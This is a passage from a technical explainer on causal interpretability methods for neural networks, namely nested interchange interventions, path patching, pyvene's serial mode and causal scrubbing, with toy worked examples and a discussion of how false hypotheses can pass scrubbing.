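The definition requires all the $i_j$ to have the same depth, but it still covers procedures that leave one source run unmodified. Inserting that run's own activations back into it adds a level of nesting without changing the computation. The same procedure can therefore be described at more than one depth, and the smallest is the one worth reporting.

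The recursion also works when variables are directions in an activation vector. The experimenter replaces $h(s_j)$ in the distributed intervention formula with the vector from the intervened source run.

### A chain of additions

The chain that adds four numbers shows the difference that nesting makes. This is again a toy example and doesn't come from a published study:

$$Y_1 = x_1 + x_2, \qquad Y_2 = Y_1 + x_3, \qquad Z = Y_2 + x_4.$$

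Let the base be [1, 1, 1, 1], let $s_1$ be [5, 5, 5, 5] and let $s_2$ be [2, 2, 2, 2]. The table gives the values in the base run under several interventions.

| Intervention | $Y_1$ | $Y_2$ | $Z$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| $Y_1$ from $s_1$ | 10 | 11 | 12 |
| $Y_2$ from $s_1$ | 2 | 15 | 16 |
| $Y_2$ from $s_2$ | 2 | 6 | 7 |
| $Y_1$ from $s_1$ and $Y_2$ from $s_2$, side by side | 10 | 6 | 7 |
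| $Y_2$ from a run on $s_2$ in which $Y_1$ came from $s_1$ | 2 | 12 | 13 |

The last two rows use the same variables and sources. When the experimenter makes both insertions in the base run, setting $Y_1$ to 10 doesn't change the answer, because $Y_1$ affects it only through $Y_2$, which she has fixed at 6. The result is 7, the same as when she intervenes on $Y_2$ alone.

For the nested version, she needs three runs:

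1. Run on $s_1$ and store $Y_1 = 10$.
2. Run on $s_2$ with $Y_1$ set to 10. $Y_2$ is now 10 + 2 = 12. Store it.
3. Run on the base with $Y_2$ set to 12. The answer is 12 + 1 = 13.

The 13 is the sum of two fives from $s_1$, a two from $s_2$ and a one from the base. No depth-0 intervention on $Y_1$ and $Y_2$ produces 13 from these three inputs, whichever one is the base. The order of the sources also matters. If the experimenter takes $Y_1$ from $s_2$ and inserts it into the run on $s_1$, then $Y_2$ is 4 + 5 = 9 and the answer is 10.

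### When nesting changes the result

Nesting can change the high-level model's predicted output only if the variable set in the source run is upstream of the variable that the experimenter stores. In hierarchical equality, $Y_1$ depends on the first two objects and $Y_2$ on the last two, so neither affects the other. Setting $Y_1$ to a value from another run therefore doesn't change $Y_2$ in the run on $s_2$, and the nested intervention has the same predicted output as the plain one.

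The same holds inside the handcrafted equality network, where the two parts are side by side in one layer, and for the experiments with learned rotations that placed both equalities in a single activation vector. Replacing the values along the directions for $Y_1$ does not change the values along the perpendicular directions for $Y_2$, so a nested version of those experiments would only have repeated the same tests with more computation.

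But if the network's parts for $Y_1$ and $Y_2$ are in different layers, the network may contain a route from the first part to the second that the high-level model leaves out. The high-level model then predicts that nesting makes no difference, so if nesting changes the network's output, that is evidence of a connection that the algorithm lacks.

Nesting also has no effect if the experimenter sets and stores the same variable. If the experimenter sets $Y_2$ to its value from $s_1$ during a run on $s_2$ and then stores $Y_2$, the stored value is still the 15 from $s_1$.

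Each additional layer needs another variable further upstream, so in a chain of $n$ intermediate variables, a depth beyond $n-1$ never changes the prediction. Depth 2 requires extending the chain above by one step, with $Y_3 = Y_2 + x_4$ and $Z = Y_3 + x_5$. If a third source consists of threes and the experimenter sets $Y_2$ to the earlier 12 in its run, $Y_3$ becomes 12 + 3 = 15. Inserting this value into a base of ones gives $Z$ = 15 + 1 = 16.

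### What an intervened source run adds

The input [5, 5, 2, 2] also produces $Y_2 = 12$ without any intervention, and swapping in $Y_2$ from that input gives the same predicted output, 13. In the high-level model, the nested intervention is therefore equivalent to a single swap.

In the network, the two swaps may insert different activations, because one comes from an ordinary run and the other from a run in which the part for $Y_1$ did not match the rest of the computation. The nested test can show whether activations from intervened runs work like those from ordinary runs.

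A network can pass every depth-0 test and still fail here. Consider another toy network for the chain of additions. The part for $Y_1$ is a neuron $a = x_1 + x_2$. A second neuron $c$, which belongs to no variable, also computes $x_1 + x_2$. The part for $Y_2$ has two neurons,

$$v = a + x_3, \qquad w = a - c,$$

and the output is

$$v + x_4 + w\,\big(w - (a - c)\big).$$

On ordinary inputs $a$ equals $c$, so $w$ is 0 and the network adds correctly. Inserting only $Y_1$ usually makes $w$ nonzero, but $w$ still equals $a - c$ in the same run, so the last term is 0. Taking $Y_2$ from an ordinary source, with or without a new $Y_1$, sets $w$ to 0, so the last term is again 0. The network therefore gives the predicted output under every single swap, joint swap and two-source intervention.

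Suppose the experimenter repeats the nested intervention. In the run on $s_2$ with $Y_1$ from $s_1$, $a$ is 10 and $c$ is 4, so $v$ is 12 and $w$ is 6. This run outputs 12 + 2 = 14, which matches the algorithm's output. But when the experimenter moves $v$ and $w$ into the base run, where $a - c$ is 0, the output is 12 + 1 + 6 × 6 = 49 instead of 13. With the natural activations from [5, 5, 2, 2], where $v$ is 12 and $w$ is 0, the base run outputs 13.

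Here $w$ is a trace of the disturbance in the source run, and only the source run contains what is needed to cancel it. Self-repair might cause milder failures of this kind in trained networks. If later components offset a disturbance within the same run, transplanting only some of the affected activations may separate the disturbance from its correction.

### Activations without a translation

To score a nested intervention, the experimenter has to know which high-level value the inserted activations represent. Under the usual convention, activations that some input produces get the value that the variable has on that input, and all others get none (Geiger and colleagues, Definition 47 in the preprint and Remark 47 in the journal version). In the toy network, no input makes $w$ equal to 6, so the pair (12, 6) gets no high-level value.

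The problem occurs even without nesting. When $Y_1$ is swapped from $s_1$ into the base, the part for $Y_2$ holds $v = 11$ and $w = 8$, a combination that no input produces either. The formal requirement for an abstraction compares every high-level variable after the intervention, so one side of its equation is undefined here. Interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) compares only outputs, and the toy network still scores 100% on all depth-0 interventions.

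If a network fully meets the formal requirement, nested tests are redundant. The requirement guarantees that the activations for $Y_2$ in the intervened source run translate to 12, and activations have a translation only if some ordinary input produces exactly those activations. The experimenter could have taken them from that input, so the nested intervention is equivalent to a plain swap. The same argument applies at every depth. Nested tests are still useful because experimenters usually measure only outputs, and because a trained network with real-valued activations is unlikely to reproduce a natural activation exactly.

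Scoring them requires a broader alignment. The simplest extension interprets activations by how they were produced, giving them the value the variable has in the high-level model under the same intervention. The pair (12, 6) then stands for 12, the predicted output is 13, and the toy network fails the test. This extension can break down in the same way as the original convention. If two procedures produce identical activations but different high-level values, the claimed match is false.

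With this extension, the experimenter assumes that the source run arrived at 12, so a failure could come from two steps. The network may have computed $Y_2$ wrongly after the first insertion, or it may have computed $Y_2$ correctly but in a form that doesn't work in the base run. Checking the output of the intervened source run helps to separate these cases, and it requires no extra run. In the toy network that output is 14, as predicted, so the failure arises when she moves the activations into the base run.

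Alternatively, she can choose a rule for reading the value from the activations themselves. In the toy network, she might read $v$ and ignore $w$, which also gives 12. Or she might read $v + w$, which for the pair (12, 6) gives 18 and a predicted output of 19. Both rules give the right value on every ordinary input, so she can't use ordinary inputs to choose between them. If she chose after seeing the results, she could turn some failures into successes, so she should fix the rule in advance and report it with the score.

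### Nested counterfactuals

Causal inference, the study of how to estimate causes and effects from data, has a close relative of these interventions. Judea Pearl's 2001 paper *Direct and Indirect Effects* deals with a treatment that affects an outcome both directly and through a mediator, such as a drug that acts partly by lowering blood pressure. Write $M(x)$ for the mediator under treatment $x$, and $Z(x, m)$ for the outcome when the treatment is $x$ and the mediator is $m$. The natural direct effect of changing the treatment from $x$ to $x'$ is

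$$Z\big(x', M(x)\big) - Z\big(x, M(x)\big).$$

The first term is the outcome under the new treatment with the mediator set to the value it would have had under the old treatment. This is a nested counterfactual, because one hypothetical value is defined in terms of another.

For a network, however, this nested counterfactual needs only depth 0. If the treatment is the input, the experimenter runs the network on $x'$ as the base and inserts the mediator's value from an ordinary run on $x$. The term "nested" therefore applies one step earlier in causal inference than it does under the definition of depth.

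Depth 1 becomes necessary when there are two mediators and the question concerns a single path. Chen Avin, Ilya Shpitser and Pearl studied such effects in their 2005 paper *Identifiability of Path-Specific Effects*. For a small example, let the first mediator affect the second:

$$M_1 = x, \qquad M_2 = 3x + 2M_1, \qquad Z = 7x + 5M_1 + M_2.$$

Changing $x$ from 0 to 1 raises $Z$ from 0 to 17. Four paths lead from $x$ to $Z$, and a suitable intervention isolates each of them.

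| Path | Run whose output is read | Inserted values | Depth | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $x \to Z$ | $x = 1$ | $M_1$ and $M_2$ from the run on 0 | 0 | 7 |
| $x \to M_1 \to Z$ | $x = 0$ | $M_1$ from the run on 1, $M_2$ from the run on 0 | 0 | 5 |
| $x \to M_2 \to Z$ | $x = 0$ | $M_2$ from a run on 1 in which $M_1$ came from 0 | 1 | 3 |
| $x \to M_1 \to M_2 \to Z$ | $x = 0$ | $M_2$ from a run on 0 in which $M_1$ came from 1 | 1 | 2 |

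In the last row, $M_1$ is 1 in the source run, so $M_2$ is 2. The base run keeps its own $M_1$ of 0 and receives only $M_2$ from the source run. Swapping $M_1$ into the base run instead would change $Z$ by 7, because $M_1$ affects $Z$ directly as well as through $M_2$.

This model is additive, so subtraction gives the same answer without nesting. Swapping $M_1$ raises $Z$ by 7, and swapping it while holding $M_2$ at its base value raises $Z$ by 5, so the path through $M_2$ contributes 2. When effects interact, subtraction can give a different number from the nested intervention.

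Path-specific effects are hard to estimate for people, because nobody can observe the same person both with and without the treatment. Avin, Shpitser and Pearl worked out conditions under which controlled experiments are enough to estimate them. Neural networks avoid this difficulty because an experimenter can rerun them on any input and, as Geiger and colleagues point out, measure and change their activations exactly. Path patching and causal scrubbing, two methods for testing claims about circuits, rely on this ability.

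### Parallel and serial interventions in pyvene

*pyvene* (Wu, Geiger and colleagues, 2024) is an open-source Python library that supports both multi-source and nested interventions. In parallel mode, it makes all the insertions in the same base run. In serial mode, it inserts activations from the first source into the run on the second source, then inserts activations from that intervened run into the base. With two sources, serial mode is a depth-1 intervention, though Wu and colleagues don't use the word "depth".

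The example uses GPT-2 small. The base is "The capital of Spain is", and the sources are "The language of Spain is" and "The capital of Italy is". In parallel mode, the layer 3 activations at "language" in the first source and "Italy" in the second replace those at the matching positions in the base. This is meant to make the model continue as if the prompt were about the language of Italy.

In serial mode, the example inserts the layer-3 activations at "language" into the run on "The capital of Italy is", then moves the layer-10 activations at the last word, "is", from that run into the base. *Introduction to pyvene* (Wu, 2024) reports "Italian" as the fourth most likely next word in both modes, with a probability of 3.4% in parallel mode and 3.6% in serial mode. *Intervening on subcomponents* (Wu, 2023) lists the ten most likely next words for the two capital prompts without interventions.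 "Italian" is in neither list, so its probability is below 2% for both prompts.

The example shows how to specify the two modes, but it is weak evidence that nesting worked as intended. It has no high-level model to predict an output, and the most likely next word in both modes is "the". GPT-2 small also has only one layer left to run after the serial insertion, because the library numbers its twelve layers from 0. The base can therefore contribute little, and the output is probably close to that of the intervened run on the Italian prompt. Printing that run's output for comparison would show how much the final insertion changes.

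If the serial example's two insertions were run in parallel mode, the activations at "is" would come from an ordinary run on "The capital of Italy is" and would overwrite most of what the word "language" had contributed at that position. The model would probably favour "Rome", just as the addition chain gives 7 rather than 13 when both insertions go into the base.

This mistake is easy to make because Stanford NLP's reference page *pyvene.models.configuration_intervenable_model.IntervenableConfig* lists parallel as the default mode. To nest interventions, an experimenter has to set the mode to serial and specify the links from the first source to the second and from the second to the base. One of the tutorial's examples sets the mode to serial but has the comment "act in parallel".

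In the 2023 tutorial, Wu uses "nested" differently, to mean choosing an attention head and then a position within that head. This specifies the target and involves no intervention on a source run.

The documented serial examples are single chains, in which each source feeds the next. The recursive definition also allows branching, where several targets take their values from separate source runs, each with its own insertions. An experimenter can build a branching intervention by hand, doing the innermost runs first and inserting their stored activations into the next runs out, until she reaches the base. This works because the library can collect activations from an intervened run and accepts fixed values as insertions.

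## Path patching and causal scrubbing as nested interventions

Geiger and colleagues show that path patching and causal scrubbing, two methods researchers use on language models, are nested interventions. Path patching has one level of nesting and measures one component's effect through one connection. Causal scrubbing nests interventions from the output back to the input and tests a complete hypothesis about the network in a single run.

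### The effect of one component on another

Swapping a component's activations affects every later component that reads them. Path patching can isolate the narrower effect that researchers often want to measure, such as how much an attention head influences the model's output through one particular later head. The survey *Unboxing the Black Box* (2025) describes this as path patching's advantage over other kinds of patching, since it lets researchers study how components affect each other.

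The researcher chooses three groups of components. The senders $\mathbf{H}$ take their values from the source input. The receivers $\mathbf{R}$ respond to the change. The frozen components $\mathbf{F}$ keep their values from the base input, so that the senders can't reach the receivers through them. (In this notation $\mathbf{H}$ is not the high-level model.)

In the first stage, she finds out what each receiver would compute if only the senders had changed. For a receiver $R$, a base $b$ and a source $s$, Geiger and colleagues write this as

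$$\mathbf{i}_R = \mathrm{IntInv}\big(\mathcal{M}, \langle s, b\rangle, \langle \mathbf{H}, \mathbf{F}\setminus\{R\}\rangle\big),$$

where $\mathcal{M}$ is the network, the first list gives the source inputs and the second gives the targets. It is an ordinary two-source intervention: the senders take their values from $s$ and the frozen components take theirs from $b$. She runs the network on $b$ with this intervention in place and stores only the activation of $R$.

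In the second stage, she inserts the stored activations into a fresh run on $b$:

$$\mathbf{j} = \mathrm{RecIntInv}\big(\mathcal{M}, \langle b,\dots,b\rangle, \langle R_1,\dots,R_k\rangle, \langle \mathbf{i}_{R_1},\dots,\mathbf{i}_{R_k}\rangle\big).$$

The senders are back at their base values in this run. The experimenter sets only the receivers, and everything after them computes as usual. Any change in the output therefore comes from the senders' effect on the receivers.

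This is a depth-1 intervention whose intervened source run uses the base input. A receiver $R$ may also belong to the frozen group $\mathbf{F}$, which is why the first formula removes $R$ from $\mathbf{F}$. This lets $R$ recompute while the other frozen receivers stay fixed, so the stored value of $R$ doesn't include their responses.

### A worked example

Here is a made-up network with two inputs:

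$$H = x_1, \qquad F = 2H, \qquad R = H + F + x_2, \qquad O = R + 10H.$$

$H$ affects the output $O$ along three paths. One goes through $R$, another goes through $F$ and then $R$, and the third goes directly to $O$. The base is (1, 1) and the source is (3, 5).

| Intervention on the base run | $H$ | $F$ | $R$ | $O$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 2 | 4 | 14 |
| $R$ from the source | 1 | 2 | 14 | 24 |
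| $H$ from the source | 3 | 6 | 10 | 40 |
| $H$ patched into $R$ alone | 1 | 2 | 10 | 20 |
| $H$ patched into $R$ alone, $F$ frozen | 1 | 2 | 6 | 16 |
| $H$ patched into $O$ alone, $R$ frozen | 3 | 6 | 4 | 34 |

Neither ordinary swap isolates a path. Swapping $R$ raises the output by 10, but 4 of that comes from $x_2$, which is unrelated to $H$. Swapping $H$ raises the output by 26 through all three paths combined.

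To patch $H$ into $R$ alone, the researcher first runs the base with $H$ set to 3, which makes $F$ 6 and $R$ 3 + 6 + 1 = 10. She then runs the base again with $H$ back at 1 and $R$ set to 10, and the output is 10 + 10 = 20. If she freezes $F$ at 2 in the first run, $R$ is 3 + 2 + 1 = 6 and the output is 16.

These results divide the total effect of 26 among three paths. The direct connection from $H$ to $R$ accounts for 16 − 14 = 2, the path through $F$ for 20 − 16 = 4, and the connection from $H$ to $O$ for 34 − 14 = 20.

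Freezing can create a mixed state that no real input produces. $F$ is twice $H$ on every real input, but in the frozen run $H$ is 3 and $F$ is 2. This causes no problem in this network because $R$ only adds. If a receiver in a trained network compared the two values, it might respond in a way that it never does on a real input, and the measured effect of the connection would include that response.

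### Effects that belong to no single path

The effects add up to 26 because every step in the network is a sum. Suppose the last step is a product instead, $O = R \times H$. The base output is then 4 × 1 = 4, and swapping $H$ gives 10 × 3 = 30, so the total effect is again 26.

Patching $H$ into $R$ alone gives 10 × 1 = 10, an effect of 6. Patching $H$ into $O$ with $R$ frozen gives 4 × 3 = 12, an effect of 8. These effects sum to 14, but the total effect is 26. The remaining 12 is an interaction, $(10-4)\times(3-1)$, which appears only when both factors change in the same run.

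The researcher has no good way to assign the 12 to one of the routes. If she patches the route through $R$ first, it contributes 6 and the direct route contributes 20. In the other order, the direct route contributes 8 and the route through $R$ contributes 18. She could average the two orders, but that would only be a convention.

The researcher's choice of starting run also affects the measurements. The direct and indirect effects that Geiger and colleagues define start from the changed run and restore one route at a time. The direct effect is then 30 − 10 = 20 and the indirect effect is 30 − 12 = 18. They add up to 38, which is more than the total effect by the same 12, because both now include the interaction. A claim that a path carries a third of an effect is therefore hard to interpret unless the researcher says which run they measured from.

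This does not mean the network is faulty. If the high-level model also multiplies, it predicts the same remainder of 12. To test that prediction, the researcher has to patch both routes in one run, as with the equality algorithm.

### Path patching in GPT-2 small

Wang and colleagues used path patching in 2022 to find their circuit of 26 attention heads in GPT-2 small. For each sender, they froze all other attention heads at their values on the original prompt but let the MLPs and normalization steps recompute. They then measured how much the logit difference changed in the final run. To measure a head's direct effect on the answer, they used the end state of the residual stream as the receiver.

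This procedure excludes any route through another attention head but counts a route through an MLP as part of the direct connection, so a "direct" effect in such results can include effects that pass through MLPs. In the additive example above, the effect of $H$ on the output through $R$ would be 2 if $F$ were an attention head and 6 if $F$ were an MLP.

In *Localizing Model Behavior with Path Patching* (2023), Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues extended the method to any number of paths at once, in any network expressible as a computational graph. They present it as a formal way to state and test claims that a behaviour is localized to certain paths. If such a claim is right, patching all the other paths together should preserve the behaviour.

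### Scrubbing a whole hypothesis

Redwood Research's *Causal Scrubbing* (2022) applies this idea to a complete high-level model. Redwood, an AI safety organization, wanted a mechanical test for interpretability claims because researchers had mostly checked them with ad hoc methods. Causal scrubbing makes, in a single run, every replacement that should be harmless if the hypothesis is true, then measures how well the network still performs.

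The hypothesis consists of a graph of the network, a smaller graph of the high-level model, and a correspondence that matches each high-level variable to a component of the network. Unlike an alignment, the correspondence does not specify how activations translate to high-level values. A connection in the network is relevant if it matches an arrow in the high-level model, and irrelevant otherwise.

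The algorithm works backwards from the output:

1. Draw a reference input at random from the data and start at the output.
2. Draw another input at random. Every component that feeds the current one through an irrelevant connection gets its activation on this input.
3. For each component that feeds the current one through a relevant connection, draw an input on which its high-level variable has the same value as on the reference.
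4. Use that input as the reference for that component, and repeat from step 2 to work out its activation. Stop on reaching the network's input.
5. Compute the current component from the activations collected in this way, and pass the result on to the component that needed it.

The researcher repeats the whole procedure for many reference inputs and averages the network's loss.

Redwood Research illustrates the method with a network that takes three numbers as input. According to the hypothesis, component $A$ computes whether the first number is greater than 3, $B$ computes whether the second is, and $D$ is True if $A$ or $B$ is True. Component $C$ also feeds into $D$, but under the hypothesis both $C$ and the third number are irrelevant.

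Let the reference input be (5, 6, 7), on which $D$ is True. The algorithm draws another input on which $D$ is True, such as (8, 0, 4). The first check succeeds on that input and the second fails, so the inputs drawn for $A$ and $B$ must give those same results. For $A$ it might draw (6, 1, 1), whose first number is greater than 3, and for $B$ it might draw (9, 2, 5), whose second number is not greater than 3. $C$ takes its activation from a random input.

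Only the first number should matter to $A$ and only the second to $B$, so the other two numbers that $A$ receives also come from another random input, and the other two that $B$ receives come from yet another. The network then computes $D$ from pieces of five inputs, none of which has to be the reference. If the hypothesis is right, the resulting value of $D$ still works as True.

In an ordinary run, all later components read the same activation of an earlier one. In a scrubbed run, they can each receive a different one, just as $H$ was 3 for $R$ and 1 for $O$ in the path patch. Scrubbing in effect patches every path separately, and Geiger and colleagues accordingly describe it as a recursive intervention on every connection in the network. (It can be slow in densely connected graphs for the same reason.)

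The appendix to *Causal scrubbing* proves two facts about these runs, for hypotheses in which the two graphs have the same shape and every path has its own copy of the input. First, the values that enter each high-level step have the same joint distribution as they do on real data. Second, the inputs are otherwise as random as they can be. Scrubbing therefore combines only high-level values that occur together in the data, although the activations that represent them come from many different runs.

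### Choosing the random replacements

Redwood Research recommends replacing the activations of irrelevant components with their activations on random inputs, rather than with zeros or averages. Calling a component irrelevant usually means that its activations hold no information relevant to the task, not that the rest of the network would work as well if those activations were set to zero. Using a random input from the data keeps the component's activations in their usual range and removes only their dependence on the current input.

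The appendix to *Causal scrubbing* describes a network trained with dropout that normally uses modules $M_1$ and $M_2$, but has a third module as a backup that does almost as well when dropout disables $M_2$. A researcher who sets $M_2$ to zero triggers the backup and concludes that $M_2$ does nothing. If she instead inserts activations from another input, $M_2$ carries misleading information and the network performs much worse. The averages that Wang and colleagues used in their knockouts could in principle trigger backups in the same way as zeros.

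It is less clear how many random inputs to use. Redwood Research uses a single random input for all the irrelevant components that feed the same component. If each had a separate input, the result would depend on how the researcher drew the graph, for example on whether an attention layer was one node or one node per head. Geiger and colleagues draw a separate input for each irrelevant component in their statement of the algorithm. They also scrub that component's own inputs in turn, so its activation can mix many inputs, whereas the original version takes it from one ordinary run. This makes the test stricter, and scores for the same hypothesis may not be comparable across versions.

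### Balanced parentheses and repeated text

Redwood Research tried the method on two small transformers. It reports results as the percentage of the loss recovered,

$$100 \times \frac{L_{\text{shuffled}} - L_{\text{scrubbed}}}{L_{\text{shuffled}} - L_{\text{model}}},$$

where $L_{\text{model}}$ is the network's ordinary loss, $L_{\text{scrubbed}}$ is its loss in the scrubbed runs, and $L_{\text{shuffled}}$ is its loss when the labels are randomly reassigned. A hypothesis gets 100% if scrubbing does no damage. Scores can also be negative or above 100%, and the appendix to *Causal scrubbing* warns that the number doesn't mean much as a fraction.

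The first transformer classifies sequences of parentheses as balanced or unbalanced. The team had already studied it by other means and arrived at three claims:

1. Three attention heads pass the important information to the output. Two of them check that the sequence has equally many opening and closing parentheses and that it starts with an opening one. The third checks that the nesting depth never becomes negative.
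2. The first two heads use only the information at the first position. This consists of the opening symbol and the overall proportion of opening parentheses, which an earlier head computes.
3. The third head uses the input at every position, and what matters there is whether the depth is negative when one reads from right to left.

Claims 1 and 2 together recovered 88% of the loss, claims 1 and 3 recovered 84%, and all three recovered 72%. The full hypothesis mixes up to 51 inputs in a single run, 42 of them for the third head.

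The drop to 72% could occur without any interaction between the claims. The two partial tests lost 12 and 16 points, which add up to the 28 points lost in the full test. We'd expect this if claim 1 caused no loss and the losses from the other claims simply added. If claim 1 did cause a loss, the sum would count it twice, and the full test would have lost more than the claims' separate losses explain. Testing claim 1 alone would distinguish these cases.

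The second transformer is a language model with two attention layers and no MLPs. It can do induction: after seeing a token A followed by B, it predicts B the next time A appears. An attention head compares a query from the current position with keys from earlier positions, and copies values from those that match. In the simplest hypothesis, the queries and values of the induction heads come straight from the tokens, and the keys come from a first-layer head that attends to the previous token. On web text where induction is likely to help, this hypothesis recovered only 35% of the loss.

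The team then revised it, and the new version recovered 86%. The revision allowed the heads to match on three consecutive tokens instead of one, and allowed the queries and values to also depend on the first layer's output at the current position. It also treated three first-layer heads that attend to earlier copies of the current token as a special case.

Part of this improvement was inevitable. Most of the changes let more information through, so the new hypothesis permits fewer replacements, and fewer replacements usually do less damage. A hypothesis in which every component needs the complete input permits no replacements, so it scores 100% for any network and explains nothing, much like the model of GPT-2 small whose only variable was the complete sum. A score is therefore useful only if we also know what the hypothesis rules out. The 35% result is more informative because it shows that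 a popular account of induction leaves out most of what this model does.

### Preserved behaviour and predicted changes

An interchange intervention usually changes high-level values, and the high-level model predicts the new output. Geiger and colleagues point out that causal scrubbing uses the high-level model only to select source inputs and never intervenes on it. Causal scrubbing tests whether the network's behaviour stays the same when it should, not whether it changes as predicted.

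The difference is smaller than it seems. For the three toy networks that compared two bits, suppose the hypothesis is that the output depends only on the parts for $Y_1$ and $Y_2$, and the whole input is treated as one node. If the reference input is (1, 1), scrubbing takes the part for $Y_1$ from some input whose first bit is 1, the part for $Y_2$ from some input whose second bit is 1, and the side route from a random input. This is a two-source intervention whose base is the random input.

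Averaged over all references, each combination of a base and two sources comes up equally often. If we count correct answers, scrubbing therefore gives the three networks 75%, 50% and 62.5%, the same as their scores on two-source interventions. The methods differ only in that an interchange test gets the expected answer from the high-level model, while scrubbing gets it from the reference, the matching input described earlier as a control for mixed states.

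But the methods give different results when the high-level values are not independent. The two algorithms for sorting numbers by size differ only on a combination of values that no number produces. Scrubbing never creates that combination, so it gives both algorithms the same score, whereas a two-source intervention can distinguish them.

Scrubbing also doesn't test whether the high-level values have the right names. Redwood Research says that it tests only whether inputs fall into the same groups in the network as in the hypothesis. Suppose a high-level model for hierarchical equality outputs False when the right answer is True, and True when it is False. It sorts the inputs into the same two groups as the correct model, so a network that solves the task gets a perfect scrubbing score, though its interchange intervention accuracy with this model would be zero. Comparing the two sets of outputs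 on ordinary inputs would reveal the mistake, but the scrubbing algorithm doesn't make that comparison.

A reader of the post asked whether one could also make replacements that should change the behaviour, and check that they do. A team member replied that this might be a good idea, but could take the network so far from its usual activations that a correct hypothesis would fail. This is the mixed-states objection again. It is weak when all combinations of high-level values occur in the data, because scrubbing then also produces these mixed states.

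### False hypotheses that pass

*Practical Pitfalls of Causal Scrubbing* (2023) tests the method on small artificial graphs for which the correct hypothesis is known. In one experiment, the graph added four digits in a fixed order, and each of 24 hypotheses specified a different order. The correct hypothesis had a scrubbed loss of 0, compared with 68.2 for shuffled labels. The loss was higher for hypotheses with more errors in the computation. Swapping the first two digits added did not change the loss, as expected, because their sum is the same in either order.

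Other false hypotheses passed because their errors cancelled. In the simplest case, the input is two bits and the correct answer is 1 if exactly one of them is 1. The network just returns the first bit, so it is wrong half the time and has an average error of 0.5. The hypothesis is that it returns the second bit. Scrubbing replaces each input with one that has the same second bit, which fixes some answers and spoils as many others, and the average error stays at about 0.5. The post counts this as full recovery. (Strictly, the percentage is undefined here, because shuffled labels also give 0.5 and the formula divides zero by zero.)

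A second example avoids that problem. The network adds up a list of numbers whose last entry is either 1 or −1, but its answer is always too high by 2. According to the hypothesis, the last entry makes no difference. When scrubbing replaces a 1 with a −1, the network's answer drops by 2 and becomes correct. When it replaces a −1 with a 1, the error grows to 4. Each happens a quarter of the time, and in the remaining half the entry keeps its value and the error stays at 2. The average is

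$$\tfrac14\cdot 0 + \tfrac14\cdot 4 + \tfrac12\cdot 2 = 2,$$

the same as without scrubbing, while shuffled labels give an error of 6. The false hypothesis therefore recovers 100%.

Both examples need a network that makes mistakes, since scrubbing can't improve on perfect answers. Both depend on averaging the loss before comparing it. Interchange intervention accuracy compares each output with the hypothesis's prediction for that input, so a better result on one input can't offset a worse result on another. Even without interventions, the network in the first example disagrees with the hypothesis on two of the four inputs, and the one in the second disagrees on all of them. The post recommends looking at the loss on individual inputs and reports that researchers at Redwood had started to do this.

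Redwood Research had already described other ways for a false hypothesis to pass. For example, a network may contain components that suppress a heuristic in case it doesn't apply, like the heads in GPT-2 small that suppress the predicted name. These components only hurt performance on inputs where the heuristic works. If a hypothesis leaves them out, causal scrubbing randomizes their activations, which can improve performance and so hide the loss from leaving out some other component.

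Independent sampling can also make noise look smaller than it is. If a network's error is the sum of two terms that are equal on every input, sampling the terms from separate inputs halves the error's variance.

The most extreme example is in the appendix to *Causal scrubbing*. The task is to guess the last bit of a number's hash, a scrambled code that the model can't compute. Half the questions are easy, and a right answer scores 2 points and a wrong one −1. The rest are hard, and a right answer scores 10 points and a wrong one −20. "I don't know" always scores 0. The model does best by guessing on the easy questions and answering "I don't know" on the hard ones, which averages 0.25 points per question.

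Under the false hypothesis, the model answers every hard question correctly. For a hard question whose answer is 1, scrubbing therefore draws an input on which the hypothesis predicts that the model answers 1. Half the time this is another hard question, and the model outputs "I don't know". The other half it is an easy question on which the model happens to guess 1, and it gets 10 points for a right answer it could not have worked out. The average on hard questions rises from 0 to 5, while the average on easy ones falls from 0.5 to 0.25. Overall, the scrubbed model averages about 2.6 points, ten times its real score, because using the hypothesis to select inputs supplies information about the right answers.

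In this case a researcher would notice that the scrubbed model does far better than the original. But in a larger hypothesis, a gain like this could cancel a loss elsewhere and leave a total close to 100%.

### The authors' replies

Buck Shlegeris, who helped develop causal scrubbing, replied to these criticisms in the comments on *Practical Pitfalls of Causal Scrubbing*. He said that the team should have presented scrubbing as a way to compute one strong prediction of a hypothesis. False hypotheses can make true predictions, so passing the test doesn't prove much. He didn't accept the complaint that the method sets too high a standard, because the replacements should have been harmless if the hypothesis were true, but he was unsure how bad a middling score is.

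He also suggested a stronger test, in which an opponent, rather than chance, picks the permitted replacements to make the hypothesis look as bad as possible. A co-author of the post agreed that judging a hypothesis by its worst result would catch their main examples, since errors can only cancel in an average, but expected it to reveal less about how wrong a hypothesis is. The appendix to *Causal scrubbing* develops a related idea, in which the opponent adds details to the hypothesis and checks whether the score changes much. This would handle all of Redwood's own counterexamples, but it doesn't yet work when the opponent wants to describe the network with a graph incompatible with the original one.

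Some readers asked why causal scrubbing compares average losses rather than the network's outputs on each input before and after scrubbing. The team answered that some of a network's behaviour is noise, and a good explanation of why the network performs well shouldn't have to reproduce it. One critic replied that a deviation that seems harmless on today's data could matter on other data, so a hypothesis that misses it is incomplete. The team also pointed out that comparing outputs can fail to detect an incomplete explanation. If a network computes $\sin x + \sin x - \sin x$, an explanation that mentions only the first of the three terms matches every output.

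I think the critics have the stronger argument when the claim is that a network runs a particular algorithm, because that claim is about each output, not just the average. The team's choice makes more sense for the question it was studying, which was why a network achieves a low loss.

A few months after publication, Shlegeris commented under Redwood Research's post that his biggest regret about the project was having thought he knew how to interpret scores like 72%. He would have been inclined to call an explanation basically correct if it had scored 95%. With the scores they got, he couldn't say whether the explanations were mostly right with small gaps or too incomplete to be useful. He proposed judging explanations by what people can do with them, such as constructing inputs that fool the network.

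In a later review, Shlegeris was more negative. He said the results had helped convince the team to stop working on interpretability, and that he didn't expect anyone to find very faithful explanations of networks beyond toy models. Another commenter replied that the method had worked reasonably well on small networks. The commenter had used his own version to check published explanations of how a network does modular arithmetic, and they held up quite well. Shlegeris still defended the recursive design because he saw no simpler way to score a whole explanation with a single number than to make every intervention at the same time.

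## How many interventions there are, and how to choose among them

Geiger and colleagues count exactly how many interventions are possible in the hand-built equality network. Each of the four positions in an input holds one of three shapes, so there are $3^4 = 81$ inputs. Swapping $Y_1$ requires a base and a source, which gives $81^2 = 6{,}561$ interventions, and swapping $Y_2$ gives the same number. Setting both variables from separate sources requires a base and two sources, which gives $81^3 = 531{,}441$ interventions.

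The network is small enough that an experimenter can run every intervention. In most other cases she has to choose a sample, and that choice affects what the score means.

### Counting the choices

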